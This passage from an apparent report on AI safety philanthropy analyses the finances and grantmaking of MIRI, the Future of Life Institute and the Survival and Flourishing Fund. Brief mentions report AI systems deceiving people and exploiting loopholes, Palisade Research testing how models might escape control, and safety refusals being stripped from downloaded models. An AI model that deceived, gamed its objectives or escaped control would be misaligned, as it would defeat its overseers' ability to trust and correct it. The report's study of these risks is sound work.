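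The conclusion depends heavily on the gap between the two dates. If researchers needed 12 years instead of 40, a modest increase in funding could decide the outcome. MIRI's staff worked on the problem for many years without solving it, which suggests a long wait. But they worked mostly on the theory of idealised reasoners and on a private project that outsiders know very little about. Open Philanthropy's advisers had already warned that the theory would probably be of little use with deep learning. The theory's failure is weaker evidence about experiments on trained models, which other organisations were running and MIRI had hardly tried.

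The argument also depends on the assumption that partial success is worthless. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. One critic in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* replied that an AI could be unsafe in many ways without killing everyone. For example, it might make a deal with people, or have no goals of its own and behave like a tool. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, pointed out that today's AI systems learn from human writing and may absorb human values from it. If either critic is right, imperfect safety methods could prevent a good deal of harm, and donors should want more of them quickly.

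Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that training makes the problem harder, because developers grow such systems without understanding them and so have less reason for confidence than if they had designed every part. He added that the optimists had no concrete plan, and that the burden of proof should not fall on those who think a powerful new technology is dangerous. These are good reasons for caution about building superintelligence, but weaker reasons for spending less on safety research, since research is supposed to help produce the missing plan.

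Safety research would still be needed after a successful halt. In the example above, the 30 extra years are useful only if somebody spends them working on safety. MIRI can accept this and still argue that other people should do that work. It had two well-known authors, a theory that had not succeeded and a message that few other charities were willing to state so bluntly. The argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of MIRI's own change than as advice to every donor.

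### The dispute over MIRI's record

MIRI's 2025 appeal was its first in six years, and some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to know what their earlier donations had paid for. The first commenter asked for a list of outputs and budgets for the past several years, and at least a rough description of any secret projects, such as the hours worked on them.

A MIRI employee, apparently Sabien, replied that the list was missing less because of secrecy than because the institute wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. The employee said that some donors were comfortable with that, and that those who preferred to buy "a specific known product" should give less to MIRI. Pressed for examples, the employee rated the early theoretical research and the book as clear successes and the 2020–21 push as a justified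 failure.

The commenter's request was reasonable, and as the commenter pointed out, other charities with changeable plans answer such questions. The complaint about budgets is only partly fair, because MIRI has published its total spending every year, though no public document shows what any single project cost. The employee's rating of the theoretical work conflicts with the 2016 review. The work's ideas may have become central to how AI safety researchers discuss agency, as the employee believes, without making AI systems much safer.

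A second argument concerned Yudkowsky's predictions. A user named Yarrow said from memory that, around 2015 or 2016, Yudkowsky had expected symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, to reach human-level intelligence before deep learning did. Yarrow thought it suspicious that Yudkowsky's conclusions had not changed when the technology did. Sabien replied that the choice of technology had never been essential to MIRI's case, which rests on how capable a system is and how precisely anyone can specify its goals. Another user quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky had dismissed traditional symbolic AI. In January 2026 Yarrow checked the old conversations, found that the recollection had some important details wrong, and asked readers to treat it as unreliable.

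That removes the most specific charge but settles little about MIRI's judgement. Collier's broader criticism still applies: Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years, and when they succeeded he drew the same conclusion about them as he had about the systems he imagined earlier. Sabien regards this as a sign that the argument is general, while to a critic it looks like an argument that no evidence could change. MIRI has some evidence on its side, since AI systems have shown deception and a tendency to exploit loopholes, as it predicted, but it has not shown that these faults must lead to extinction.

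### The 2026 budget and the latest fundraising

In its 2025 appeal, MIRI projected that it would spend about $8 million in 2026, with a wide margin of error and an upper estimate of more than $10 million. The middle projection consisted of $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research.

Research share = $2.3 million ÷ $8.1 million = 28%

Like the 23% for 2025, this is an upper bound. The true share must be much lower, because most of the governance team's work is counted as research and the appeal mentions only "a small amount" of technical alignment research by MIRI's own staff.

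In 2024 MIRI had 28 employees over the year, and their pay, benefits and payroll taxes averaged about $175,000 each. At that rate, the $2.1 million for people in the research budget would employ about 12. The next table shows what the technical share would be for different numbers of alignment researchers among those 12.

| Assumption for 2026 | Technical safety research | Share of $8.1 million |
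|---|---|---|
| The whole research budget | $2.30 million | 28% |
| Three alignment researchers | $0.53 million | 6% |
| Two alignment researchers | $0.35 million | 4% |
| One alignment researcher | $0.18 million | 2% |

A share of 2% to 6% best fits the word "small". The 2025 accounts slightly support this estimate. At the end of that year, MIRI held $192,911 that donors had reserved for an "Eisenstat Research Program", probably named after Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who has worked on MIRI's theoretical research. If the programme is technical and spent all of this money in 2026, it would account for about 2% of the budget.

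The appeal's target was $6 million, the amount MIRI expected to be short of reserves worth two years of spending. It sought $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which would match donations dollar for dollar. MIRI announced afterwards that it had raised "just over $1.8M" and secured all the matching funds. It did not specify whether the $1.8 million included the match, but the terms imply that it did not, because donors had to give at least $1.6 million themselves to secure the full grant. If so, the appeal raised about $3.4 million, or 57% of the target, and donors gave 41% of the $4.4 million sought from them.

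The accounts for 2025 show only $2.29 million of donations and grants, so at least $1.1 million of that total was probably recorded in 2026. MIRI spent $7.66 million in 2025, more than the $7.1 million it had forecast in the appeal, and finished the year with net assets of $12.4 million.

Another anonymous Ethereum investor joined the list of donors who have given at least $500,000 in 2026, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No newer budget or year-end appeal is readily available. The institute plans to publish its 2026 accounts in late 2027.

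## The Future of Life Institute, 2014 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute began in 2014 as a mostly volunteer group led by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and within a year it was funding AI safety research at universities. Like MIRI, it later turned to advocacy, but it had far more money, thanks to a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. Its accounts are also harder to interpret than MIRI's, because it transferred much of that gift as "grants" to organisations that its own directors run.

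### The 2015 research grants

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. He had just taken part in the institute's conference in Puerto Rico, which helped change Holden Karnofsky's mind about expert opinion. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, wrote that most of the money would go to technical AI research, and the rest to AI research in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

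According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute asked for proposals for research projects by individuals or small teams, and for new centres for policy and forecasting. It received almost 300 and, after an expert review that Tegmark (2015) called "grueling" in *And the winners are…*, chose 37 teams to share roughly $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, which worked with the institute on the evaluation, contributed $1,186,000. The institute had planned to award about $6 million, so this money probably paid for proposals that would otherwise not have been funded.

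Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives the cost of two awards that were not for technical research.

| Award | Amount | Share of $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge | $1.5 million | 21% |
| Study of how to keep AI weapons under human control | $136,000 | 2% |
| All other projects | About $5.4 million | 77% |

The centre does not count as technical because the institute wanted centres to work on policy and forecasting. At most 77% of the money therefore went to technical research, and the true share must be lower because some of the remaining projects were in law and economics. If the institute kept to its plan of giving technical work a majority, the share was between 50% and 77%, or $3.5 million to $5.4 million. That is $1.2 million to $1.8 million a year, compared with MIRI's total spending of $1.76 million in 2016. Counting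 projects instead of dollars would make the programme look more technical than it was, because one of the 37 awards took a fifth of the money.

None of this research counts toward the institute's own technical share, because the grantees did the work. The institute itself was small. It reported no salaries from 2014 to 2020, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and it spent only $468,809 in 2020.

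### Buterin's gift

In 2021 the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent Vitalik Buterin a vast number of their tokens to get publicity, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026). Buterin sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He then split the remaining tokens equally between the Future of Life Institute and CryptoRelief, which used part of the money for medical infrastructure in India.

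The institute's half was worth $665.8 million on paper, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. That was about 1,400 times what the institute had spent the year before. But few people were buying the tokens, and a large sale would drive down the price. The institute got roughly $500 million for them, though Buterin had expected it to get $10 million to $25 million, according to another news story carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

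The institute's tax data broadly support that figure. They show $670.5 million in contributions in 2021 and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales, which leaves $547 million. The institute still held $537 million at the end of the year.

The Future of Life Institute announced that it would spend $25 million of this money over several years on grants for reducing existential risk. This amount matched the top of Buterin's expected range but was only about 5% of what the institute had actually raised.

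### Where the $372.7 million went

A year later the institute had almost no assets left on its own balance sheet. The next table uses the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* and the activity statements published with them.

| The institute's net assets in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | $537.1 million |
| Income from donations, dividends and interest | +$4.4 million |
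| Losses on investments | −$150.8 million |
| Grants | −$372.7 million |
| All other spending | −$6.3 million |
| End of the year | $11.6 million |

The institute gave at least half of the $372.7 million to two new organisations it had set up. The Lightcone Foundation received $162.6 million and the Future of Life Foundation received $25.0 million.

Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile compiled from tax filings, wrongly dates both grants to 2025. Cause IQ shows the Future of Life Foundation receiving its $25,025,000 in 2022. Had that grant been made in 2025, only $1.7 million of the institute's grants that year would have been left for everyone else. The Lightcone Foundation's return for 2022, as compiled by Siviq, shows $162,587,667 from related organisations, which matches Kindora's figure to the dollar and is more than three times the institute's total spending in 2025.

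| Recipient of 2022 grants | Amount | Related to the institute? |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162.6 million | Yes |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25.0 million | Yes |
| Improve the News Foundation | $3.0 million | Not listed as related |
| Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project | $1.1 million | Shared a director by 2025 |
| Good Ventures Foundation, for AI fellowships | $0.2 million | Not listed as related |
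| Not identified | About $181 million | Unknown |

The last three named grants have the same faulty dates in Kindora's list, but they fit only 2022. Kindora lists only US recipients, so a foreign one could account for the missing $181 million. The money seems more likely to have gone to another related organisation than to an outside one. The largest grant named in the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) was $1.1 million for Wise Ancestors, and the institute would probably have mentioned giving an outside group a hundred times as much.

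The Lightcone Foundation holds reserves for the institute. In 2022 it had no employees, and its four directors, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, were also directors of the institute. It finished that year with $147.7 million. Since then, nearly all the institute's income has come from related organisations: $21.05 million in 2024, and the $45.2 million from Lightcone in 2025.

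The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* puts income for the year at about $85,000, while its tax return shows $21.1 million of contributions. The figures differ because the annual report leaves out money from related organisations and treats it as a withdrawal from an endowment. That treatment is more accurate, since no new donor had given $21 million.

Without the rule on related transfers, a field-wide total could count the same dollar three times: when the institute moved it to Lightcone, when Lightcone returned it, and when the institute gave it to an outside group.

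Lightcone can't support the institute at its 2025 rate for long. If all the related-party money since 2022 came from Lightcone, its investments only held their value, and it made no other grants, it had about $84 million at the end of 2025, enough for less than two more years at that rate. The support could last much longer if the missing $181 million is still within the group.

### Spending from 2023 to 2025

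The next table combines the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 with its 2025 *Financial Statements*.

| Spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | $9.20 million | $7.26 million | $26.72 million |
| Marketing and communications | $0.96 million | $1.86 million | $5.79 million |
| Payroll | $2.59 million | $3.56 million | $5.02 million |
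| Legal and professional fees | $1.90 million | $2.03 million | $4.37 million |
| Contracts and awards | $0.66 million | $1.19 million | $2.00 million |
| Travel and events | $0.49 million | $0.85 million | $1.72 million |
| Everything else | $0.52 million | $0.64 million | $0.57 million |
| Total | $16.32 million | $17.40 million | $46.19 million |

Spending on marketing and communications grew sixfold in two years, and by 2025 it exceeded spending on the institute's staff. Marketing, communications, travel and events together cost $7.5 million in 2025, which was 16% of the institute's total spending, or 39% of its spending excluding grants.

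Lobbying, as tax law defines it, is a small part of this. The institute spent $401,201 on it in 2024, up from $89,004 in 2021, according to tax data compiled by Siviq. The definition mostly covers attempts to influence particular laws, so it excludes much of the institute's policy work, such as briefing diplomats and publishing recommendations.

The annual report lists $5.3 million for all policy work in 2024, while the tax return lists $3.0 million. Total programme spending is the same in both, so the institute must have counted about $2 million of the same work as policy in the annual report and mostly as education and outreach in the tax return. Policy work therefore took 18% or 31% of the institute's 2024 budget, depending on the document used.

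The 2025 accounts don't name the grantees, but most of the $26.7 million probably went to outside groups this time. Accounting rules require charities to disclose significant dealings with related organisations, and the institute's note lists money received from them and costs shared with them, but no grants to them.

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes eight of the awards without giving amounts. One supports reporting on the links between large technology companies and governments. Others went to a faith-based initiative in Utah, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy, and HITRECORD, which makes films and television. Only one of the eight might include technical safety research. It went to CARMA, an organisation that researches ways to lower the risks from AI and argues for them publicly. The page leaves out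 the many grants the institute made that year through calls for proposals, so the eight awards aren't enough to work out how the $26.7 million was divided.

### Technical grants and fellowships

The Future of Life Institute's best year for technical research since 2015 seems to have been 2023. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 grants and the amount of each.

| Grant in the 2023 annual report | Amount | Technical safety research? |
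|---|---|---|
| FAR AI, a safety research group | $1,858,000 | Clearly |
| Alignment Research Center, for its model-testing team | $1,401,000 | Clearly |
| Redwood Research | $500,000 | Clearly |
| Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, through a support charity | $481,000 | Clearly |
| Ought and the Center for AI Safety | $380,000 | Possibly |
| Ten other grants | $3,968,000 | No |
| Total | $8,588,000 | |

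Between 49% and 54% of this money went to technical research. Even 49% is slightly too high, because the grants to FAR AI and Redwood were for general support, and Redwood also ran a shared office. The other ten grants funded such things as policy think tanks, forecasts of AI progress, and university courses on existential risk.

It would be natural to assume that these 16 grants make up most of the $9.2 million that the institute's accounts show for 2023. They almost certainly don't. According to Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, the institute made 12 grants to US organisations in 2024, three times as many as in 2023, but their total value was 29.7% lower. That implies four grants in 2023, worth about $8.94 million. Four entries in Kindora's list add up to exactly that:

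$6,511,558 + $2,100,000 + $292,264 + $35,000 = $8,938,822

The largest was another transfer to the Lightcone Foundation. The second went to the Improve the News Foundation, which tries to help readers see past controversies. The other two supported foreign research institutions and The Future Society, an AI governance group. None of the four went to FAR AI, Redwood or the Alignment Research Center.

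The technical grants must therefore have come from somewhere else, probably a donor-advised fund. The annual report labels its figures "Amount Recommended", which is consistent with such a fund because its donors only recommend grants. In 2022 the Lightcone Foundation put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The institute had also given the community foundation $10 million, probably in 2021. The two payments would have covered most of the promised $25 million programme.

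If this is right, the tax returns understate the institute's support for technical research. They show no grants to technical safety groups in 2023, although the institute recommended more than $4 million for them that year.

The institute also funds young researchers directly, through the Vitalik Buterin fellowships in AI existential safety. The first class, announced in 2022, had eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher. The institute chose three students and one postdoctoral researcher in 2023, and two of each in 2024. According to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, the 2026 fellowship gives a student at a US, UK or Canadian university tuition, fees and a living stipend of up to $40,000 a year for five years, and $10,000 a year for research expenses.

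Cost per student before tuition and fees = 5 × ($40,000 + $10,000) = $250,000

On the same terms, the 13 students chosen by 2024 would cost up to $3.25 million over five years, plus tuition and fees. The fellowships are open both to people who do technical work and to people who analyse how AI might cause a catastrophe, so a strict count can include each one only as possible technical research. Most of the money also seems to come from outside the institute's accounts. The students would need up to $650,000 a year before tuition, but the institute's return for 2024 shows only $125,000 of grants to individuals in the US and lists no university among its US grantees.

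### The technical share in 2024

For 2024, the institute's audit shows $7.26 million in grants, while its annual report shows $8.45 million for grantmaking. Its tax return accounts for the difference almost line by line.

| Grantmaking in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to charities, in the audit | $7,262,618 |
| Other awards that the tax return counts as grants | $195,000 |
| "Grant service contracts" | $990,295 |
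| Grantmaking, in the annual report | $8,447,913 |

The audit lists the second and third items under "contracts and awards" because the money did not go to charities as grants. The annual report counts them as grantmaking because they belong to the same programme. Both figures are valid, but shares calculated from them are not comparable with each other.

The tax return also names every US organisation that received a grant, which makes it possible to limit the technical share fairly tightly.

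| Part of the $8.45 million | Amount | Technical safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | $365,000 | Clearly |
| The other 11 US organisations | $5,920,957 | No |
| Foreign grants | $1,046,661 | Possibly |
| Individuals in the US | $125,000 | Possibly |
| "Grant service contracts" | $990,295 | Possibly |

The 11 organisations received money for work such as investigating AI's effects on global risk, studying the consequences of nuclear war, supporting journalists, and designing a course on imagining better futures. The largest grant for a single organisation's work was $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research but mainly builds a community and tries to influence policy.

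Technical research therefore received between 4% and 30% of the institute's grantmaking in 2024, or 2% to 15% of its $17.4 million total spending. The lower end is more plausible because some of the foreign and individual grants were $15,000 awards for papers on AI's effects on poverty, health and climate, and the institute's highlights for the year include no technical research group.

Under this report's main rule, which leaves out grants to other organisations, the institute spent $10.1 million on its own work in 2024. Almost all its staff worked in policy, communications or operations, so the only spending line likely to include technical research is "contracts and awards". That gives a technical share of 0% to 12%. The same method gives 0% to 9% for 2023 and 0% to 10% for 2025.

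The institute's $1.45 million payment to Mithril Security in 2024 is hard to classify. The French company was the institute's highest-paid contractor that year, and the payment was for "compute security R&D". The institute also took part in a 2024 funding round for hardware-enabled guarantees, which are features built into AI chips that could show or restrict what the chips are doing. Mithril's work probably served the same purpose, which would make it technical governance. Counting it as technical safety research instead would raise the upper bound for 2024 by about 14 percentage points, or less if the "contracts and awards" line already includes the contract.

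Technical grants fell from about half of the named grants in 2023 to a few per cent in 2024, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The 2023 figure comes from a list of recommended grants, most of which were not in the accounts, and the 2024 figure comes from the accounts. If the donor-advised fund made technical grants in 2024 that the annual report did not mention, the real fall was smaller.

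### Buterin's objection and the case for policy work

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from the institute's strategy. He said that before he donated, it had shown him a roadmap that covered all the main existential risks, along with projects to promote peace and good "epistemics" (people's ability to find out what is true). It had since moved towards cultural and political action, a decision he questioned.

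Buterin was particularly worried about open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and warned that rules meant to stop people from making biological weapons could end in a ban on it. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses, but someone who has downloaded the model can often remove that training. A government that relied on such refusals would be tempted to forbid publishing capable models. Such a ban would leave a few companies and governments in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

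Buterin would rather fund defences, an approach he calls d/acc. He favours open-source technology that makes attacks less likely to succeed, such as secure hardware and systems that detect a new pandemic early. These defences would protect people even from developers who ignored the law, and they don't require anyone to decide who may use AI.

The accounts partly support his description of the change. Marketing and communications took 6% of the institute's spending in 2023 and 13% of a much larger budget in 2025. But the institute also followed much of the roadmap. It paid for research on nuclear war, and between about 2021 and 2023 it gave $8.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, the sort of project that "epistemics" suggests. Its contract with Mithril covered work close to the secure hardware that Buterin recommends. The institute seems to have added a large political campaign to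 its earlier work, and the campaign has grown faster than the rest.

The institute did not have to follow Buterin's wishes, since he gave the money without conditions. It states on its finances page, which it updated after his post, that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. Neither point addresses his argument that the campaign could do harm.

Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, had already made the case for policy work in their letter for the 2024 annual report. They argued that AI companies' voluntary commitments were inadequate and that the pursuit of profit pushed companies to cut corners on safety. As evidence they cited the institute's AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts assessed six leading developers. Stuart Russell, a panellist, concluded that nothing the companies were doing gave "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety", and doubted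 that systems built with present methods could ever have one.

This is a serious argument against funding only technical research. A safety method that makes a model slower or more expensive puts its developer at a disadvantage, so companies may not use it unless their rivals must too, and a donor could fund excellent research that has no benefit. The Index is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because the institute chose the panel and was already campaigning for regulation. Developers have also adopted some safety methods that no law required, especially those that make their products more useful.

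Policy work can also cost little compared with what it might achieve. The institute's best example is the European Union's AI Act. In August 2021 it urged the European Commission to deal with general-purpose AI, systems such as GPT-3 that can do many tasks. The Slovenian presidency of the EU then proposed to exempt these systems. The institute kept lobbying, and in May 2022 the French presidency proposed requirements for the systems' developers. Those requirements were still in the version that the European Parliament passed in June 2023.

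The institute describes its role as "instrumental", but many other people were trying to influence the same law, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have drawn legislators' attention to general-purpose AI anyway. Still, the advocacy cost so little that even a small chance of having changed the law could justify it. The institute spent about $440,000 on staff for EU advocacy in 2022, which was 10% of the $4.4 million it spent on its own activities and slightly less than its 2023 grant for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

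The risk that advocacy will backfire depends mostly on the policies proposed. According to InfluenceWatch, some critics say the institute's proposed limits on open-source models would protect the largest technology companies, because start-ups would struggle to comply. The institute takes no money from those companies and has no obvious financial reason to help them, but a rule can favour large companies unintentionally. Restrictions on open models could also hold back safety research, since researchers outside the big companies need access to a model's internal workings to study them.

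These objections apply to one group of policies. The institute has also lobbied for more government spending on AI safety research. That lobbying carries little of the same risk and could bring in far more money than it costs. In 2023, Tegmark urged US senators to support more federal research funding, cybersecurity standards and legal liability for developers. None of these requires banning open models, although strict liability might discourage companies from releasing them.

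Campaigns can also do harm by turning people against a cause. The institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, attracted over 33,000 signatures and worldwide press coverage, but some of the experts whose research it cited disowned it. Other scientists complained that it distracted from more immediate problems such as job losses. Publicity can't easily undo that kind of disagreement among experts, and legislators who hear it may decide to wait. However, 28 countries, including the US and China, acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm at a summit in Britain that November, so the dispute did not stop governments from taking the subject seriously.

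Buterin's argument is strongest as a warning about scale. A charity can correct a mistake fairly quietly when it spends $440,000 on legislative detail, but not when it spends millions of dollars on public campaigns, because the supporters, opponents and slogans they create will remain after it changes its mind. The institute has not yet shown that it can get major US laws passed through such campaigns. Its main American effort in 2024 was for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed despite support from AI experts, labour unions and well-known artists.

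## Funds that divide money across existential risks

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund mainly make grants, whereas the Future of Life Institute also runs its own campaigns. The three funds treat AI as one of several threats to humanity's future, so they have to decide how much of their money should go to technical AI safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes enough detail for outsiders to check how it divides its money. In 2025 it recommended 10% to 29% for technical research and almost half for policy, advocacy and forecasting.

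### Three ways of choosing

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of the three, and it finds most of its grants through its own research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders updated on 1 November, counts 119 grant staff at Coefficient, 43 of them on AI-focused teams. Specialists can examine one group in depth, as they did with MIRI in 2016. But a researcher they haven't noticed may have no way to reach them unless Coefficient is inviting proposals on a topic it has chosen.

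The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, chose its grants from applications. Its part-time managers made 100 to 200 grants in a typical year, usually of $10,000 to $150,000. Most went to individuals and new projects, so the share that went to technical AI safety depended heavily on who applied. The fund was less independent of Open Philanthropy than it looked, because the two shared some staff for about two years, as *EA Funds organisational update* explained.

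In August 2026 the fund's managers decided to step down and close it because, as they wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. The fund's giving had already fallen from $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Since 2023, Giving What We Can had relied on only these two funds to allocate its own pool for catastrophic risks, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Small donors therefore lost both options in a year when large donors were giving more than ever.

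The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets a changing panel of outsiders decide which grants to make. Jaan Tallinn has funded it since 2019. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, joined him and paid for almost half of the main round, according to Manifund. The fund's yearly total has grown from $2 million in 2019 to about $64 million in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who has served on the panel three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created the fund largely so that he could truthfully tell people he didn't control the decisions.

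### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

An applicant first needs a small, fast grant from one of about 40 "speculators", who each control roughly $400,000 to $500,000. This grant guarantees a place in the next full round. Tallinn and the organisers then choose four to twelve "recommenders" to read the applications, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* (the "S" stands for "simulation").

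For each applicant, a recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar would be and how much money the applicant could receive before another dollar became worthless. The value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line between those two points unless the recommender bends the line, for example because the first $100,000 would pay for something vital and the rest would not. The recommenders discuss their disagreements over several meetings and revise their figures.

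The donor draws the same kind of line for each recommender to set how much to defer to that person. Software then hands out the budget in steps of about $1,000. At each step, it gives the money to the recommender whose next dollar the donor values most, who passes it to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. Each grant lowers the value of the next one, so the money spreads out. The donor can still change the final amounts.

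If the line is straight, the calculation is simple:

Value of the next dollar = value of the first dollar × (1 − money received ÷ most the applicant can use)

Suppose two recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $120,000 to divide between three applicants: a safety laboratory, a campaign and a vaccine project. Each applicant can use up to $100,000. Both recommenders value the laboratory's first dollar at 6. Anna values the campaign's first dollar at 10 and the vaccine project's at 0, and Ben does the reverse. Anna gives to the campaign first. After $40,000, its next dollar is worth only 6 to her, the same as the laboratory's first, so she begins to divide her money between the campaign and the laboratory. Ben does the same with the vaccine project and the laboratory.

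| Method (invented figures) | Laboratory | Campaign | Vaccine project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben each direct $60,000 | $18,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Software averages their scores | $47,000 | $36,500 | $36,500 |
| Anna directs $90,000 and Ben $30,000 | $31,000 | $59,000 | $30,000 |

The laboratory has the best average score but gets the least money under the first method, because it is no recommender's favourite. The organisers intend the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender, which helps unusual ideas that a committee would reject. Technical groups that everyone respects but nobody champions may do badly. To offset this, the 2025 round included a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's scores and allocated $3.58 million, about a tenth of the money.

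The donor's weights also made a large difference in 2025. The fund had asked three recommenders to look for work on fairness and three to look for work on freedom, meaning ways to stop AI from concentrating power. Each group had an estimated $2 million to $4 million to direct, but the fairness recommenders directed $1.80 million and the freedom recommenders $13.99 million.

### The 2025 round, grant by grant

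The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants totalling $34.33 million. The 2026 round has 115 grants totalling $63.13 million, but the 2025 list is the better one to classify because the organisers have revised the 2026 figures since September and withdrawn one grant because of the recipient's public statements.

The next table sorts all 88 grants by what each recipient mainly does. Nearly all are for general support and not tied to a project.

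| Type of work | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, clearly | 11 | $3.51 million | 10% |
| Technical research, possibly | 22 | $6.60 million | 19% |
| Technical governance | 3 | $1.66 million | 5% |
| Policy, advocacy and forecasting | 33 | $16.42 million | 48% |
| Field-building | 9 | $2.47 million | 7% |
| Other risks and causes | 10 | $3.68 million | 11% |
| Total | 88 | $34.33 million | 100% |

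Lower bound = $3.51 million ÷ $34.33 million = 10%

Upper bound = ($3.51 million + $6.60 million) ÷ $34.33 million = 29%

Technical AI safety received 13% to 38% of the grants by number, which differs from its share of the dollars because the clearly technical grants averaged $319,000 and the policy grants $498,000. It received 11% to 33% of the money for AI alone. Counting forecasting as safety research would add about 8 percentage points to each of the main bounds, for the AI Futures Project ($2,035,000) and the forecasting site Metaculus ($750,000).

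Seven of the 11 clearly technical grants support mathematical theory about how AI systems reason, a tradition MIRI began. They went to Sam Eisenstat's research programme ($593,000), John Wentworth ($258,000), David Lorell ($230,000), James Payor ($202,000), Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL ($140,000) and two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network ($165,000 and $79,000). The other four grants, which pay mostly for work on trained models, went to FAR AI ($919,000), the evaluation group METR ($548,000), the interpretability group Timaeus ($276,000) and a laboratory at the University of Toronto ($101,000).

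Theory received 47% of the clearly technical money. Eisenstat's programme alone got more than METR, which tests whether new models have dangerous abilities. MIRI used to fund some of this theory itself but has since dissolved the team that did it. Tallinn's money has partly replaced MIRI's, even though Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted in 2016 that such work would help with deep learning. There is still a case for funding it, because very few other donors will and the field may be wrong about which approach will work.

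The 22 uncertain grants could go either way for different reasons.

| Why the grant is uncertain | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Research mixed with training or events | PIBBSS ($1,014,000), Center for AI Safety ($289,000), MATS ($289,000), AI Safety Camp ($200,000), Foresight Institute ($175,000) | $1,967,000 |
| Tests on real models, done to inform officials | Palisade Research ($1,133,000) | $1,133,000 |
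| Theory that may be too broad or too philosophical | ACS Research ($706,000), Topos Institute ($220,000), Center on Long-Term Risk ($200,000), Live Theory ($128,000), Mathematical Metaphysics Institute ($85,000) | $1,339,000 |
| Work on the values or fairness of AI systems | Angelina Wang's laboratory at Cornell ($170,000), Meaning Alignment Institute ($149,000), Compassion in Machine Learning ($83,000), Creed.Space ($80,000) | $482,000 |
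| The announcement gives little more than a name | Medronho ($564,000), Missing Measures ($338,000), Flourishing Future Foundation ($300,000), Ulyssean ($186,000), Augur ($160,000), Mindstream Project ($100,000), Zig Zag Technology ($30,000) | $1,678,000 |

Palisade is the hardest of these grantees to classify as technical or non-technical. It shows officials what current models can do and how they might escape control. Its experiments on real systems can reveal faults, but their purpose is to persuade. Reclassifying its grant changes the technical share by more than three percentage points.

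Some borderline cases don't affect the technical share. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($565,000) works on both AI policy and biological risks, and the table lists it under policy. The ILINA Program ($369,000) is listed under field-building but could also count as policy. MIRI ($1,607,000) is listed under policy because it now works mainly on advocacy, although a large part of its budget still goes to research, mostly on governance.

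An independent count, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), used a similar method of minimum and maximum amounts. Based on each recipient's website, it estimated that $28.2 million to $30.6 million went to AI and $2.3 million to $2.9 million to biosecurity. It does not separate technical research from other AI funding, but its total for AI is close to the $30.7 million in the first table above.

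Two of the ten grants for other causes fit the Extropians' aims. Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, got $667,000, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. The Vitalism Charity Project, which promotes longer life, got $220,000. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million for "human self-enhancement", arguing that more intelligent people could better keep pace with AI. Transhumanist and safety work still share a donor, as they did in the 1990s, but most of the money now goes to safety.

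### Why technical research got so little

The recommenders knew that other donors were interested in technical research. Mowshowitz said he gave direct research support a low priority in 2024, partly because other funders could easily see its value. He most valued groups that influence government and AI company policies, and he also favoured theory outside the mainstream. The 2025 results fit those preferences, though he was only one of twelve recommenders.

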